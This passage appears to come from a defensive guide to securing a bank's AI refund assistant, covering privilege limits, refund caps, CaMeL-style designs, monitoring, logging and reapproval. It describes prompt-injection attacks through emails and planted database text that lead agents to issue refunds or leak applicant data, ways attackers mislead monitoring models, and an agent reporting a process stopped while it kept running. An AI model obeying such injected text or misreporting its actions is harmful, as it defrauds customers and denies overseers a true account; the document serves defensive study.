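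### The least data and the fewest tools

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. For agents, the required access changes from one conversation to the next. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a traditional security policy governs a fixed piece of code, whereas an agent needs a policy for each task. Ji and Wu (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, count any action beyond what the user's task needs as privilege escalation.

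The bank can do much of this with ordinary software around the assistant. When a customer logs in, the software gives the assistant access to that customer's account only. An email should not give it access to any account, because anyone can forge a sender's address. The assistant can answer general questions by email and ask the customer to log in for the rest.

The design of the refund tool matters even more. A tool that accepts any amount up to $200 and any destination lets an attacker choose both. A narrower tool would accept only the reference number of a fee the bank has charged in the last 90 days. It would look up the amount itself, return the money to the account that paid the fee, and block a second refund of the same fee. The most a fraudster could then steal through their own account is the fees they had paid. The assistant could no longer make goodwill payments, so staff would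 have to handle them. The narrower tool is probably the cheapest large improvement available to the bank, but the loss calculations below assume the bank has kept the broader one.

### Short-lived credentials

A traditional access key is a string of characters that works for anyone who has it. NIST notes that such keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs, and they may stay valid for years.

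The alternative is a token, a digital pass that specifies what its holder may do and when the permission ends. At the start of each conversation, the bank could issue one that works for 15 minutes and only on one customer's account. Someone who found it in a log the next day could not use it because it would have expired. The bank can also tie the token to a private key that stays with the assistant, so that a copied token is useless without the key.

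Short-lived tokens protect against theft and forgotten keys, but they do little against prompt injection, because a hijacked assistant uses its own valid token.

### Hard limits outside the model

An attacker who can override the model's instructions can also override a spending limit written in them. The limit belongs in the refund software, which receives every payment request and can therefore enforce the limit exactly.

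*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compares agents with operating systems, which became trustworthy when protection moved from individual programs into a small core that every program had to pass through. In its experiments on three deployed command-line agents, one tool enforced a boundary that another did not, and a process kept running after the agent had reported stopping it. If staff suspend the example assistant, they should confirm the suspension in the refund software instead of asking the assistant.

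A second language model that monitors the agent is not a substitute for a hard limit. *Ring-0 by Default* found that such a monitor evaluates text that the agent controls, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that hostile inputs can exploit gaps in the second model's reasoning too. The monitor may still be useful as an extra filter.

Hard limits are also easier to test. *Bounded Agents* (2026) assumes the attack has already succeeded and inserts the malicious tool call directly. The bank can replace its language model with a short script that requests a $201 refund, a second refund of the same fee and another customer's records. If any request goes through, a limit has failed. The test doesn't require emails that could trick the model, and its result still applies after the supplier changes the model.

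### The largest loss in a day

The bank would lose the maximum of $10 million a day if an attacker controlled the assistant all day, every conversation ended in a single $200 refund, and the bank recovered nothing. A daily refund cap of $20,000 would stop the attack after 100 refunds.

| Limits in force | Largest refund loss in a day |
|---|---|
| $200 per refund | $10 million |
| $200 per refund, and staff stop the attack after one hour | About $417,000 |
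| $200 per refund and $20,000 a day in total | $20,000 |
| The same, plus $200 a day per account, with refunds going only to five accounts the attacker holds | $1,000 |

The one-hour figure assumes that conversations arrive evenly through the day. If the tool allows several refunds in one conversation, both uncapped figures are too low. The table covers only refunds, and a day's access to customer records could cost the bank far more than $20,000.

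The software should check and update the cap's running total in a single step. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together when the total is $19,800 may both pass, even if together they take it over the cap. A rolling 24-hour total is better than a cap that resets at midnight, which allows $40,000 within a few minutes, half on each side of midnight. Refunds above the cap should go to staff instead of being refused, because an attacker could otherwise use up the cap to block honest customers.

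The right cap depends on the volume of legitimate refunds. If these total $15,000 on a typical day and $19,000 on the busiest, a daily cap of $20,000 will rarely block one. A $100,000 cap would multiply the possible loss by five and let through few additional legitimate refunds.

### CaMeL: a plan that hostile text cannot rewrite

None of these limits stops the assistant from obeying a hostile email within its permissions. In 2025 Google DeepMind published CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"), a design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It extends an idea that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, and uses two language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

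1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan, a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees an email, a web page or the result of a tool call.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It calls the tools and stores their results as variables.
3. When the plan needs a fact from a piece of text, a quarantined model reads the text and returns a value, such as a date or an amount. This model has no tools.
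4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. CaMeL's name for these labels is "capabilities".
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or blocks the call.

Suppose a logged-in customer asks the assistant to refund a fee they complained about by email. The plan fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the fee's reference number, looks up the fee and refunds it if the bank charged it by mistake. Hidden text in the email cannot add a step, such as sending a bank statement to a stranger. It can still make the quarantined model return a false amount, which is why the policies are needed. One could require that every refund amount come from the bank's own ledger.

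CaMeL does not fully suit this bank because it trusts the user's request. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, identify this as a gap, and it is a serious one here because the customer typing the request may be the fraudster. When an email arrives on its own, it is both the request and the untrusted text. The bank could instead write and review a fixed plan for each common request and let customers supply only the data. Tallam and Miller suggest storing known-safe plans to save time, but for a bank the added security may matter more than the time saved.

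### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated workplace, banking, messaging and travel settings, with attacks planted in what the agent reads. Tallam and Miller cite an early result in which CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks.

Later reruns of CaMeL found greater drawbacks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran it on the 16 banking tasks with two newer models, three times each, with its policies on and off. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the released code and ran it on all 97 tasks.

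| Test | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, policies off | 66 of 96 (69%) | 5 of 622 |
| Garby and colleagues, policies on | 36 of 96 (38%) | 0 of 588 |
| SecureClaw's rerun | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |

SecureClaw's own system completed 59 of the 97 tasks. Garby and colleagues' attack counts cover only the runs that finished.

Separating the two models stopped most of the attacks in the first row. In about two-thirds of the banking cases, the attack needed a tool call that no sensible plan for the user's task would contain. The policies stopped the rest, but they also blocked legitimate tasks, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file.

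A zero in the last column can also mean that the agent did very little. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 cases in which CaMeL stopped the attack but left the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of them the agent made at most two tool calls and then stopped. All of these runs used one model, MiniMax-M2.7, which often wrote valid but incomplete plans.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks that involve several agents working together. Giving each agent CaMeL cut task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Many failures occurred because the privileged model has to write the whole plan before it sees any data, so it cannot add a step when a result is unexpected.

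CaMeL also costs more to run and may be slower. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as an undefended agent for the median task. Tallam and Miller estimate that checking ten emails could take over ten seconds, which is a long wait in a customer chat.

### Faults in CaMeL and later designs

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's labels can miss a leak. Suppose a plan sets a flag to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if the customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so the flag keeps its original public label even though it now reveals that the balance is high. The plan may then send an email that depends on the flag. CaMeL also retries failed plans outside the part of the system that tracks labels, and repeated failures can reveal a secret one bit at a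 time. An attacker cannot create such a plan through a hostile email, but a model's mistake or a dishonest user might produce one.

Their own agent, Randori, runs on an interpreter with machine-checked proofs that labels follow the data. With its policies on, it completed 36 of 48 banking runs using GPT-5.2, compared with 18 of 48 for CaMeL. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. Randori completes more runs partly because a plan may approve a particular use of untrusted data before anyone has read it. Both successful attacks exploited this permission. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file. The evidence comes from only 16 tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain.

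CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs. The bank could require an approval step before every change of address. If a plan lacked that step, the software would reject it and show the privileged model which path broke the rule, so that the model could write a better plan. The check treats loops cautiously, so it will also reject some safe plans.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes another design, TACIT, which removes some of CaMeL's restrictions on what a plan can contain. The agent writes code in Scala, and the compiler checks what each piece of code may access.

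False information is harder to deal with. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, and kept up to 57% of leading models' performance. They showed that an attacker can still steer a plan down one of its own branches, for example with an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice. At the bank, a fraudster could write a convincing but false account of why a fee was wrong. If the plan refunds fees that "appear mistaken" and the quarantined model classifies the fee that way, the bank issues the refund even though the account contains no hidden instruction. The bank therefore still needs the refund cap with CaMeL.

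### What one agent may pass to another

Protecting each agent separately doesn't always stop an attack from passing between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each using CaMeL without extra policies. A coordinator asked a database agent for information on job applicants, then asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The database agent and the coordinator treated it as data, but the coordinator copied it into its request to the messaging agent, which trusted the whole request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

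The proposed remedy splits every request between agents into a trusted instruction and a separate set of data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. In tests on five models, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% with no defence to 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and to zero with the two-part requests. On the maintenance tasks, the change lowered task completion by a further 3.2 percentage points. The zero rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-5.5 also had a zero rate with no defence, and the attacks were not adapted to the new design.

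If the example bank's complaint-summary tool sends its output to the refund assistant, the instruction should be a fixed sentence, such as "assess the fee complaint in the attached summary", and the summary should be passed as data. The request should also carry the customer's identity, so that the refund software can reject anything that customer is not entitled to request. Neither agent should gain permissions because the other called it.

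### Approval and supervision

Some decisions still need a person, either in the loop (approving each action in advance) or on the loop (supervising, with the power to step in). At 50,000 conversations a day, a new one starts every 1.7 seconds on average, so a person on the loop can stop a run of bad refunds only after the first has been issued.

People are also poor at watching for rare events. Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, collects the evidence from psychology:

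- Attention fades. In studies of air traffic control, industrial inspection and military surveillance, people detected less the longer they watched.
- People miss what they rarely see. Airport screeners overlooked rare targets, and inspectors of nuclear weapons parts found a smaller share of defects as defects became less common.
- People come to trust a system that is usually right, and check it less.

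Most of these studies involve people looking at images or signals, so the size of the effect may differ for someone reading refund requests. But that job is also long and repetitive, with few faults to find.

Breeden, who runs Deep Future Analytics, concludes that a second language model should read the assistant's messages first and pass the doubtful ones to people. Suppose 50 of the day's 50,000 conversations are hostile, and the second model flags 45 of them along with 2% of the honest ones. Staff then review 1,044 conversations, of which about one in 23 is hostile instead of one in 1,000, so they see enough real attacks to stay alert. At a minute each, the reviews take about 17 hours, or just over a working day for two people.

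The second model can also fail. Breeden acknowledges research suggesting that a model used as a judge may share the biases of the model it checks. In response, Breeden proposes that staff write a list of specific statements that must be true of a compliant message. The second model then checks each statement instead of answering a vague question, such as whether the message is ethical. For the bank, one statement might be that every fee in the reply matches the price list.

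Checking with a second model works well for accidental errors but less well for attacks, since an attacker can write text that misleads both models. In the example above, five hostile conversations get past the filter, and an attacker who learns why will send more like them. Staff should therefore also review a random sample of what the second model clears. Breeden's *Model Risk Management for Large Language Models in Financial Services* sensibly suggests also running the same checks on human agents' messages, so that the bank can compare them with the AI's.

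### When approval is worth the delay

Let q be the share of requests that are fraudulent or mistaken, d the share of those that a reviewer catches, L the loss from each one, and c the cost of a review, including the customer's wait. Approval pays for itself when

q × d × L > c

If 1% of refund requests are bad, reviewers catch 80% of them and each review costs $2, requiring approval is worthwhile only for losses above $250. The assistant's refunds are capped at $200, so the bank would do better to rely on the cap and supervision. During an attack, the share of bad requests might rise to 5%, which would lower the threshold to $50. An automated alert could then turn on the approval requirement until the attack ends.

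For changes of address, by contrast, a $2 review saves $4 on average if only one request in 1,000 is fraudulent but each fraud costs the bank $5,000. Requiring approval is also sensible for actions whose harm is hard to price or undo, such as sending account records outside the bank.

Tallam and Miller propose a similar division. Read-only actions on open data need only a basic automatic check, changes within the user's own files need a quick confirmation if they involve untrusted data, and irreversible or external actions need strong approval. Keeping approval requests rare also helps people review them carefully. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them, and attackers already exploit this habit by flooding people with login prompts.

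Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the assistant, because a hostile email may have shaped its summary. The approval screen should show the fee, the account history and the original email, all taken from the bank's own records.

### Signs that the limits are failing

Permissions tend to accumulate because people add access when a project needs it, but nobody complains about access that is no longer used. If the bank added 12 permissions last year and removed none, that is an early warning that its access reviews are probably a formality. The bank can check which permissions the assistant has used in the last 90 days and remove the others. It can also give every permission an end date, so that somebody has to ask for it again.

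To find shared accounts, an auditor can pick ten refunds and ask which agent issued each one and for which customer. If the logs show only "service account", several programs may be using the same login. A key that appears in two places at once is another sign.

The hardest failure to recognise is a reviewer who approves almost everything without checking it properly. A high approval rate doesn't prove this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only 1% were bad. Review time is better evidence, since nobody can read an email and check a fee in four seconds. The best test is to plant known bad requests in the queue, with payment blocked. If reviewers catch nine out of 20, d is 45% instead of the assumed 80%, and the loss at which approval pays for itself rises from $250 to about $444. The bank should then send reviewers fewer requests and give them more time for each,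 or drop approval for small refunds and lower the cap.

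## Monitoring the live system and reapproving it after changes

A daily cap limits how much an attacker can steal in one day, but it does not detect the theft. The example bank's legitimate refunds come to about $15,000 a day, so a fraudster could take almost $5,000 a day more without reaching the $20,000 cap. If nobody noticed for three weeks, the bank would lose about $100,000.

To notice problems in time, the bank needs records of what the assistant reads and does, and staff with time to review suspicious cases. It also needs to know when the assistant has changed, because last month's test results may not apply to this month's version.

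### What to record

The bank has to log whatever an auditor would need to reconstruct a refund without asking the assistant.

| Record | Contents for one refund | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Exact model version, settings, filter versions, and a hash of the bank's instructions | Was this the system the bank approved? |
| Inputs | The customer's messages, and each email, document or account record the assistant read, with its source and time of arrival | Which text could have influenced the model? |
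| Stored memory | Notes the assistant read or wrote | Did an earlier conversation matter? |
| Tool calls | Every request and its result, including refused requests | What did the assistant try to do? |
| Guardrail decisions | Each filter's score, threshold and verdict | Did any filter come close to blocking the attack? |
| Human actions | Who approved or overrode the refund, when, and what their screen showed | Did a person examine the request? |
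| Outcome | The ledger entry, and any later complaint or reversal | Where did the money go? |

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and any edit to the file changes the code. Narayanan and Nagaraj store a hash of each agent's instructions, so a scan can reveal an edit that nobody approved. Records of refused tool calls are also worth keeping, because a blocked request for $201 costs the bank nothing but may be the first sign of an attack.

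Ren and colleagues list ten signals that a firm should record for a trading agent, and rank them by how often published studies record them. Studies most often record the agent's own reasoning and stated confidence, although these are the weakest evidence. Records from outside the agent's control rank ninth, and tests of whether a decision repeats on identical inputs rank last. In the survey's fictional trade, the agent's books show 3,000 shares but the broker's statement shows 2,800, a discrepancy that the agent's reasoning would not reveal. The bank's equivalent is to compare the assistant's refund requests with the payments ledger every day.

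Standard logging software will not capture everything. Ren and colleagues point out that the OpenTelemetry conventions, a common format for agent logs, have no field for the purpose of an order or the date a piece of data applies to. The bank would have to add its own fields, such as one for the fee that each refund reverses. It should also label every record with its conversation number, or staff will spend the first hours of an incident matching timestamps.

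### Protecting the record

Software outside the assistant should keep the log, so that a hijacked assistant cannot leave anything out. The refund software can record each payment request, and the software that passes text to the model can record each input.

People can also tamper with logs. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include insiders among their attackers, with access to logs, prompts and model versions that they could use to steal data or prevent a return to an earlier version. One defence is to chain the records together. For each record rᵢ, the software computes

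hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

where H is a hash function and hᵢ₋₁ is the code for the previous record. Anyone who alters an old record changes its code and every later one. If the bank copies the latest code each hour to a system that the assistant's engineers cannot change, an auditor can recompute the chain and find the alteration. The chain can't detect a record that was false when the software wrote it, which is another reason to compare the log with the ledger.

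The log will also contain account details and customers' emails, which makes it a target for attackers. If the bank chains hashes of the texts instead of the texts themselves, it can delete an old email for privacy reasons without breaking the chain, though nobody can then read what the email said. Hostile emails also remain dangerous in storage, because if staff ask a language model to summarise the log, an instruction hidden in an email enters that model's input. The summarising model should therefore have no tools.

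### Watching the whole application

A filter that checks only the assistant's replies would miss the fraudster's white text, because the customer gets a polite refund confirmation like hundreds of others sent that day. The evidence is in the email and the payment request.

In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that firms should treat attacks on LLM applications as normal operating conditions and monitor the entire application. They pattern this monitoring on endpoint detection and response, in which a security team continuously watches a company's computers and responds to suspicious activity. They divide an application's work into eight stages, from the user's first message to the delivered reply, and match each type of attack to the records that could expose it.

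Some of these records suit the example bank well. If a tool should return "yes" or "no" but returns a paragraph, somebody may have planted an instruction there. If one help document turns up in many unrelated conversations, an attacker may have written it to rank highly in searches. Software can also count invisible characters and compare a text before and after converting look-alike letters to standard ones. Ren and colleagues describe a test in which researchers used such letters and hidden text to alter headlines on a single day. The annual returns of the trading strategies tested fell by 3.67 percentage points on average, and by 17.70 in the worst case.

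Other signals would work less well at a bank. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for imperative phrases in incoming text, but honest complaints usually contain requests, such as "please refund this fee today". Theirs is a position paper, so a bank should test each signal on its own traffic before relying on it.

### Declining quality or an attack?

The same change in a measure can mean that the assistant has got worse or that somebody is attacking it. Quality problems usually affect many customers at once and often start with a release or a change in the bank's products, while attacks tend to involve a few accounts or similar texts.

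| What staff see | More likely a decline in quality if | More likely an attack if |
|---|---|---|
| More blocked messages | Blocks rise for all customers within hours of an update | A few accounts or near-identical texts cause most of them |
| More refunds | They are small and follow a change in fees | They are close to $200 and go to new accounts |
| More tool calls per conversation | Most conversations get longer | The extra calls have nothing to do with the customer's request |
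| More complaints about wrong answers | They concern one product or topic | Customers report actions they never requested |

Average error rates are good for detecting declining quality but nearly useless for detecting attacks. Suppose a system handles 50,000 conversations a day and 0.5% of them, or 250, go wrong for ordinary reasons. Chance alone typically moves that number by about 16, the square root of 250. Twenty successful attacks would raise it to 270, an increase only slightly larger than the usual variation.

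Consistency can mislead too. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, had a small language model decide 32 real credit applications, with its settings fixed so that it would repeat itself. Its decisions and records were identical in every repetition, but it had approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom an earlier statistical model had denied. Han therefore also measures how much the decisions vary:

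D = −Σ pₐ log pₐ / log m

Here pₐ is the share of cases that receive action a, and m is the number of possible actions. D is 0 if every case gets the same action and 1 if the cases are spread evenly across the actions. When Han passed the applications through a chain of 50 agents, 30 of the 32 received the same action out of three possible ones, which gives D = 0.21. The bank shouldn't aim for any particular value, because honest requests are not spread evenly. But if D falls suddenly, the assistant may have started refusing every refund.

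Narayanan and Nagaraj go further by monitoring changes in an agent's written reasoning, because an agent can keep giving the same answers for different and possibly exploitable reasons. In their simulation of 17 agents, the method flagged every agent whose reasoning had drifted and none of the healthy ones. Real agents are messier than simulated ones, and their written reasoning may not match what the model did.

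In the same simulation, a common shortcut for setting the alarm threshold flagged about 90% of the healthy agents in the highest-risk tier because it ignored differences in sample size. Small samples vary more by chance, so a threshold derived from large samples causes constant false alarms when applied to small ones. Before turning an alarm on, the bank can run it over a month of ordinary traffic to see how often it would have sounded.

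### Working through a day's alerts

Suppose 20 of the day's 50,000 conversations are attacks. The bank has a detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations, which sounds excellent. It raises 18 true alerts and about 500 false ones:

0.90 × 20 + 0.01 × 49,980 ≈ 18 + 500 = 518

Only 3.5% of the alerts are real, because attacks are rare. Reviewing them all at five minutes each takes 43 hours, so the bank would need more than five full-time reviewers. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only 0.036% of honest conversations.

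The bank can reduce the review workload by applying risk tiers to individual conversations and starting with those that could do the most damage. Suppose 500 honest conversations and 10 of the attacks lead to a refund request, and the detector flags nine of these attacks and five of the honest requests. Staff can review all 14 in 70 minutes and hold the payments until they finish. But the 10 attacks that don't lead to a refund request get no review, and fraudsters may be using some of them to practise for later attacks.

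Another way is to combine signals. Suppose a second detector, based on payment patterns instead of text, catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of honest conversations. If the two detectors make mistakes independently, requiring both to flag a conversation will catch 72% of attacks (0.9 × 0.8) but wrongly flag only 0.02% of honest conversations (0.01 × 0.02).

| Which conversations staff review | Attacks flagged | False alerts | Hours a day | Attacks missed |
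|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any that the text detector flags | 18 | 500 | 43 | 2 |
| Refund requests that the text detector flags | 9 | 5 | 1.2 | 11 |
| Any that both detectors flag | 14 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Any that either detector flags | 20 | 1,489 | 126 | Fewer than 1 |
| Refund requests that the text detector flags, and others that both flag | 16 | 15 | 2.6 | 4 |

The option in the last row is probably the best choice for this bank. It takes 6% of the work required by the option in the first row and catches about two fewer of the 18 attacks. One of the four attacks it misses involves a refund.

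These figures depend heavily on the detectors making independent errors. Two detectors that both read the email will tend to make the same mistakes. If the second also flagged half of the honest conversations that the first had flagged, requiring both to flag a conversation would leave 250 false alerts instead of 10, and 22 hours of work. A text classifier and a payments rule are much less likely to share errors than two text classifiers.

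The bank can score each conversation and investigate the highest scores first, instead of applying a strict rule. Before any alert, the odds of an attack are 20 to 49,980, or about 1 to 2,500. An alert from the text detector multiplies the odds by 90, because it is 90 times as likely in an attack as in an honest conversation (0.90/0.01). An alert from the payments detector multiplies them by 40. Both together bring the odds to about 1.4 to 1, a 59% chance of an attack. The bank can also group near-identical texts, so that 18 copies of one email need only one investigation.

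In practice the bank doesn't know that there were 20 attacks, and the 90% comes from a test on attacks already collected. Reading random unflagged conversations is a slow way to check that figure. With two missed attacks a day, a daily sample of 500 would find one about every 50 days. The red team can get an answer much sooner by sending attacks from test accounts and counting how many raise an alert. Each batch should include some attacks that nobody has tried before.

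### Changes that need a new decision

The approval covers a particular combination of model, instructions, tools, data and purpose. If any of these changes, the evidence that the assistant is safe may no longer apply.

| Change | What may no longer hold | Work before reapproval |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's model update | The model's decisions and its resistance to attack | Rerun the regression tests and have the red team try new attacks |
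| New tool or wider permission | The largest possible loss | Recalculate the loss, set the tier again and test the hard limits |
| Edited instructions | The purpose and restrictions that the validators examined | Have a second person read the edit, then rerun the tests |
| New data source | The list of people who can put text in front of the model | Update the threat model and attack through the new source |
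| New use | The validation as a whole | Treat it as a new use case |
| New arrangement of agents or filters | The results for the complete system | Test the whole chain |

People tend to underestimate the last kind of change. Han gave 32 invented financial cases to one small model working alone and to a chain of ten agents built on the same model. Each setup made exactly the same decisions when rerun, but the two agreed on only 16 cases. A change in one agent can also affect the agents that depend on it. When one agent failed validation in Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, their system automatically blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running. The example bank could link its complaint-summary tool to the refund assistant in the same way.

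A sensible rule is to run the automatic tests after every edit and require a human decision if the edit changes a field in the inventory entry, affects a restriction, or makes a test fail. If even trivial edits needed committee approval, engineers would find a way around the process. Each new version should be compared with the last approved version, because ten small edits may each look harmless compared with the one before but together turn a complaints assistant into a sales assistant.

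### Fixed review dates or events?

On a fixed schedule, the bank reviews the assistant every quarter or year. A change made at a random time waits an average of about 45 days for a quarterly review, during which the assistant handles some 2.3 million conversations. Under event-driven reapproval, the change triggers the review.

Han proposed the event-driven approach for financial agents in August 2026, arguing that a bank should renew an agent's authority after any material change to the underlying model, the arrangement of agents or the evidence the bank keeps. The concern is mainly with audit. If an examiner asks in March why the assistant refused a refund the previous September, the bank may have only the March version to test.

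The studies behind the proposal show that updates can change decisions even when the bank changes nothing. Han gave the 32 invented cases to four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, spanning 185 days, with three runs per case. The second release made the same usual decision as the first in every case. The third matched the first in 29 cases, and each changed decision was more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy". The fourth differed from the first on different cases than the third did, so a stable overall rate of change did not identify which past decisions needed checking. With only 32 cases, three changes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 25%.

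Another study used an ordinary statistical credit model, which rules out randomness as an explanation for the changed decisions. Han refitted the model on more data and compared the two versions on 1,937 applicants. The AUC barely moved, from 0.7901 to 0.7899, so a bank that tracked only AUC would have missed that 23 applicants got a different decision. One applicant's score fell from 0.5580, above the 0.55 threshold for denial, to 0.5488, which changed the decision from denial to referral to a person.

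These results are good evidence for reviewing changes when they happen. They don't show that event-driven reviews catch more failures than reviews on fixed dates, because Han did not compare the two. Han also slightly overstates the contrast with existing practice, since SR 11-7 already called for validation of material changes. The proposal is more original in treating a supplier's update, or the loss of a setting needed to repeat a decision, as a material change.

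Reviews triggered only by events can miss some risks. Customers' questions can drift for a year without any single event, attackers can improve while the assistant stays the same, and nobody can review a change they haven't detected. The bank should use events as the main trigger but also schedule regular reviews in case no event prompts one, perhaps every six months for the refund assistant and every two years for a low-tier drafting tool.

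### Pinning, staged release and rollback

Version pinning means requesting a specific dated release of the supplier's model instead of the newest one. It lets the bank decide when to make most model updates, and it should be the default for high-tier systems.

A hosted model pinned to a dated release can still vary in its behaviour. In Han's tests, a Claude model pinned this way and set to be as repeatable as possible departed from its usual decision once in 320 runs, while a small model on a local computer gave its usual decision in all 320. One departure is too few to estimate a rate. A pinned model also misses the supplier's later security improvements, and the supplier eventually withdraws it.

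To detect unannounced changes, the bank can run a fixed set of test conversations every night and compare the actions the assistant takes. If a change alters 9% of decisions, roughly the rate in Han's test, 32 conversations have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered decision. A change that affects one decision in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations to detect with the same confidence.

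When the bank adopts a new version, it can first run that version in shadow mode, where it receives copies of live conversations but cannot reply or use tools that change anything. The new version might then serve 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone. While serving 1% of customers, it handles 500 conversations a day. If the ordinary failure rate doubles from 0.5% to 1% of conversations, failures rise from about 2.5 to 5 a day, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Over a week, they rise from about 18 to 35, which is clear enough to stop the release.

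A staged release is a much weaker test of security. With 20 attacks a day, a version serving 1% of customers would receive about one attack every five days, so a week without incidents is little evidence that it is secure. The red team has to attack the new version directly. During the staged release, a separate refund cap for the 1% group, set at $200 a day in proportion to its share of traffic, would limit the refunds lost to any mistake.

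Rollback is a return to the previous version. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list insecure updates and the lack of rollback among the common weaknesses of deployed systems. The bank should save the model version, instructions, filters and tool settings as one package, because nobody has tested old instructions with a new model. After a rollback, notes stored by the new version may still influence the old one, and the old version may have a weakness that the update had fixed.

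The supplier may also have stopped serving the old model, so the bank needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the supplier, such as switching off the refund tool and sending those requests to staff. At 500 requests a day and four minutes each, that takes about 33 hours of work a day, or four to five people, and the bank should decide in advance who they will be.

### Retirement

Before retiring the assistant, the bank should find out what depends on it. Another system may use its summaries, and customers will keep writing to its email address for months.

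Staff can then stop new conversations, finish the open ones and revoke the assistant's keys. They should try each old key to confirm that it no longer works. Next, they should delete stored notes and search indexes built from customer documents, and have the supplier delete any copies it holds and confirm the deletion in writing. They should keep logs for as long as customers can dispute a refund or the law requires. The collection of past attacks is worth keeping permanently, because the replacement will face the same fraudsters.

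A supplier that withdraws a model sets the date by which the bank must stop using it. If the contract guarantees three months' notice and reapproval takes four, the assistant will either go offline for a month or run on a model the bank has not approved. The bank can check for this gap when it signs the contract.

### What to demand from a supplier

A buyer can reasonably ask for:

- a dated version that the supplier will not alter, and the version number in every response;
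- notice before any update or withdrawal, with a period in which both versions run;
- notice before the supplier removes a setting that the bank uses for testing;
- attack success rates for that exact version, with a description of the attackers and the number of attempts;
- prompt warning of security incidents, including those at the supplier's own suppliers;
- permission to attack the model, and the supplier's logs after an incident.

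The request about settings comes from Han's experience. Temperature controls how random each choice of words is, and setting it to zero makes replies more repeatable. When Han tried to do this with Claude Opus 5, the service rejected the setting because Anthropic had withdrawn it. Anthropic had never let customers control the random seed, the starting number that determines the random choices.

Suppliers of closed models generally will not hand over the model, so the bank cannot keep a copy to rerun old decisions. In such cases, Han advises giving the agent less authority or running a model locally. For refunds, the bank can also have ordinary software decide whether a fee qualifies, so that staff can rerun that decision years later without the model.

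Suppliers also withhold much of their safety information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of this information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. These reasons are fair, but without the information a bank cannot check much of what its supplier claims.

### Outside auditors by 31 December 2026

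Some outside checking is planned. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and engage outside auditors to check their models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee to review compliance by the same date.

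As of 6 December, the deadline was more than three weeks away. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the commitment remains voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract with auditors.

Two of the six already have outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion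 in this work over five years, so a bank may reasonably question how independent Accenture's findings will be.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The arrangements are short and narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months under scoped access rules, who may say publicly what limited their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees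 that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise but thinks OpenAI is plausibly right that it satisfies the accord.

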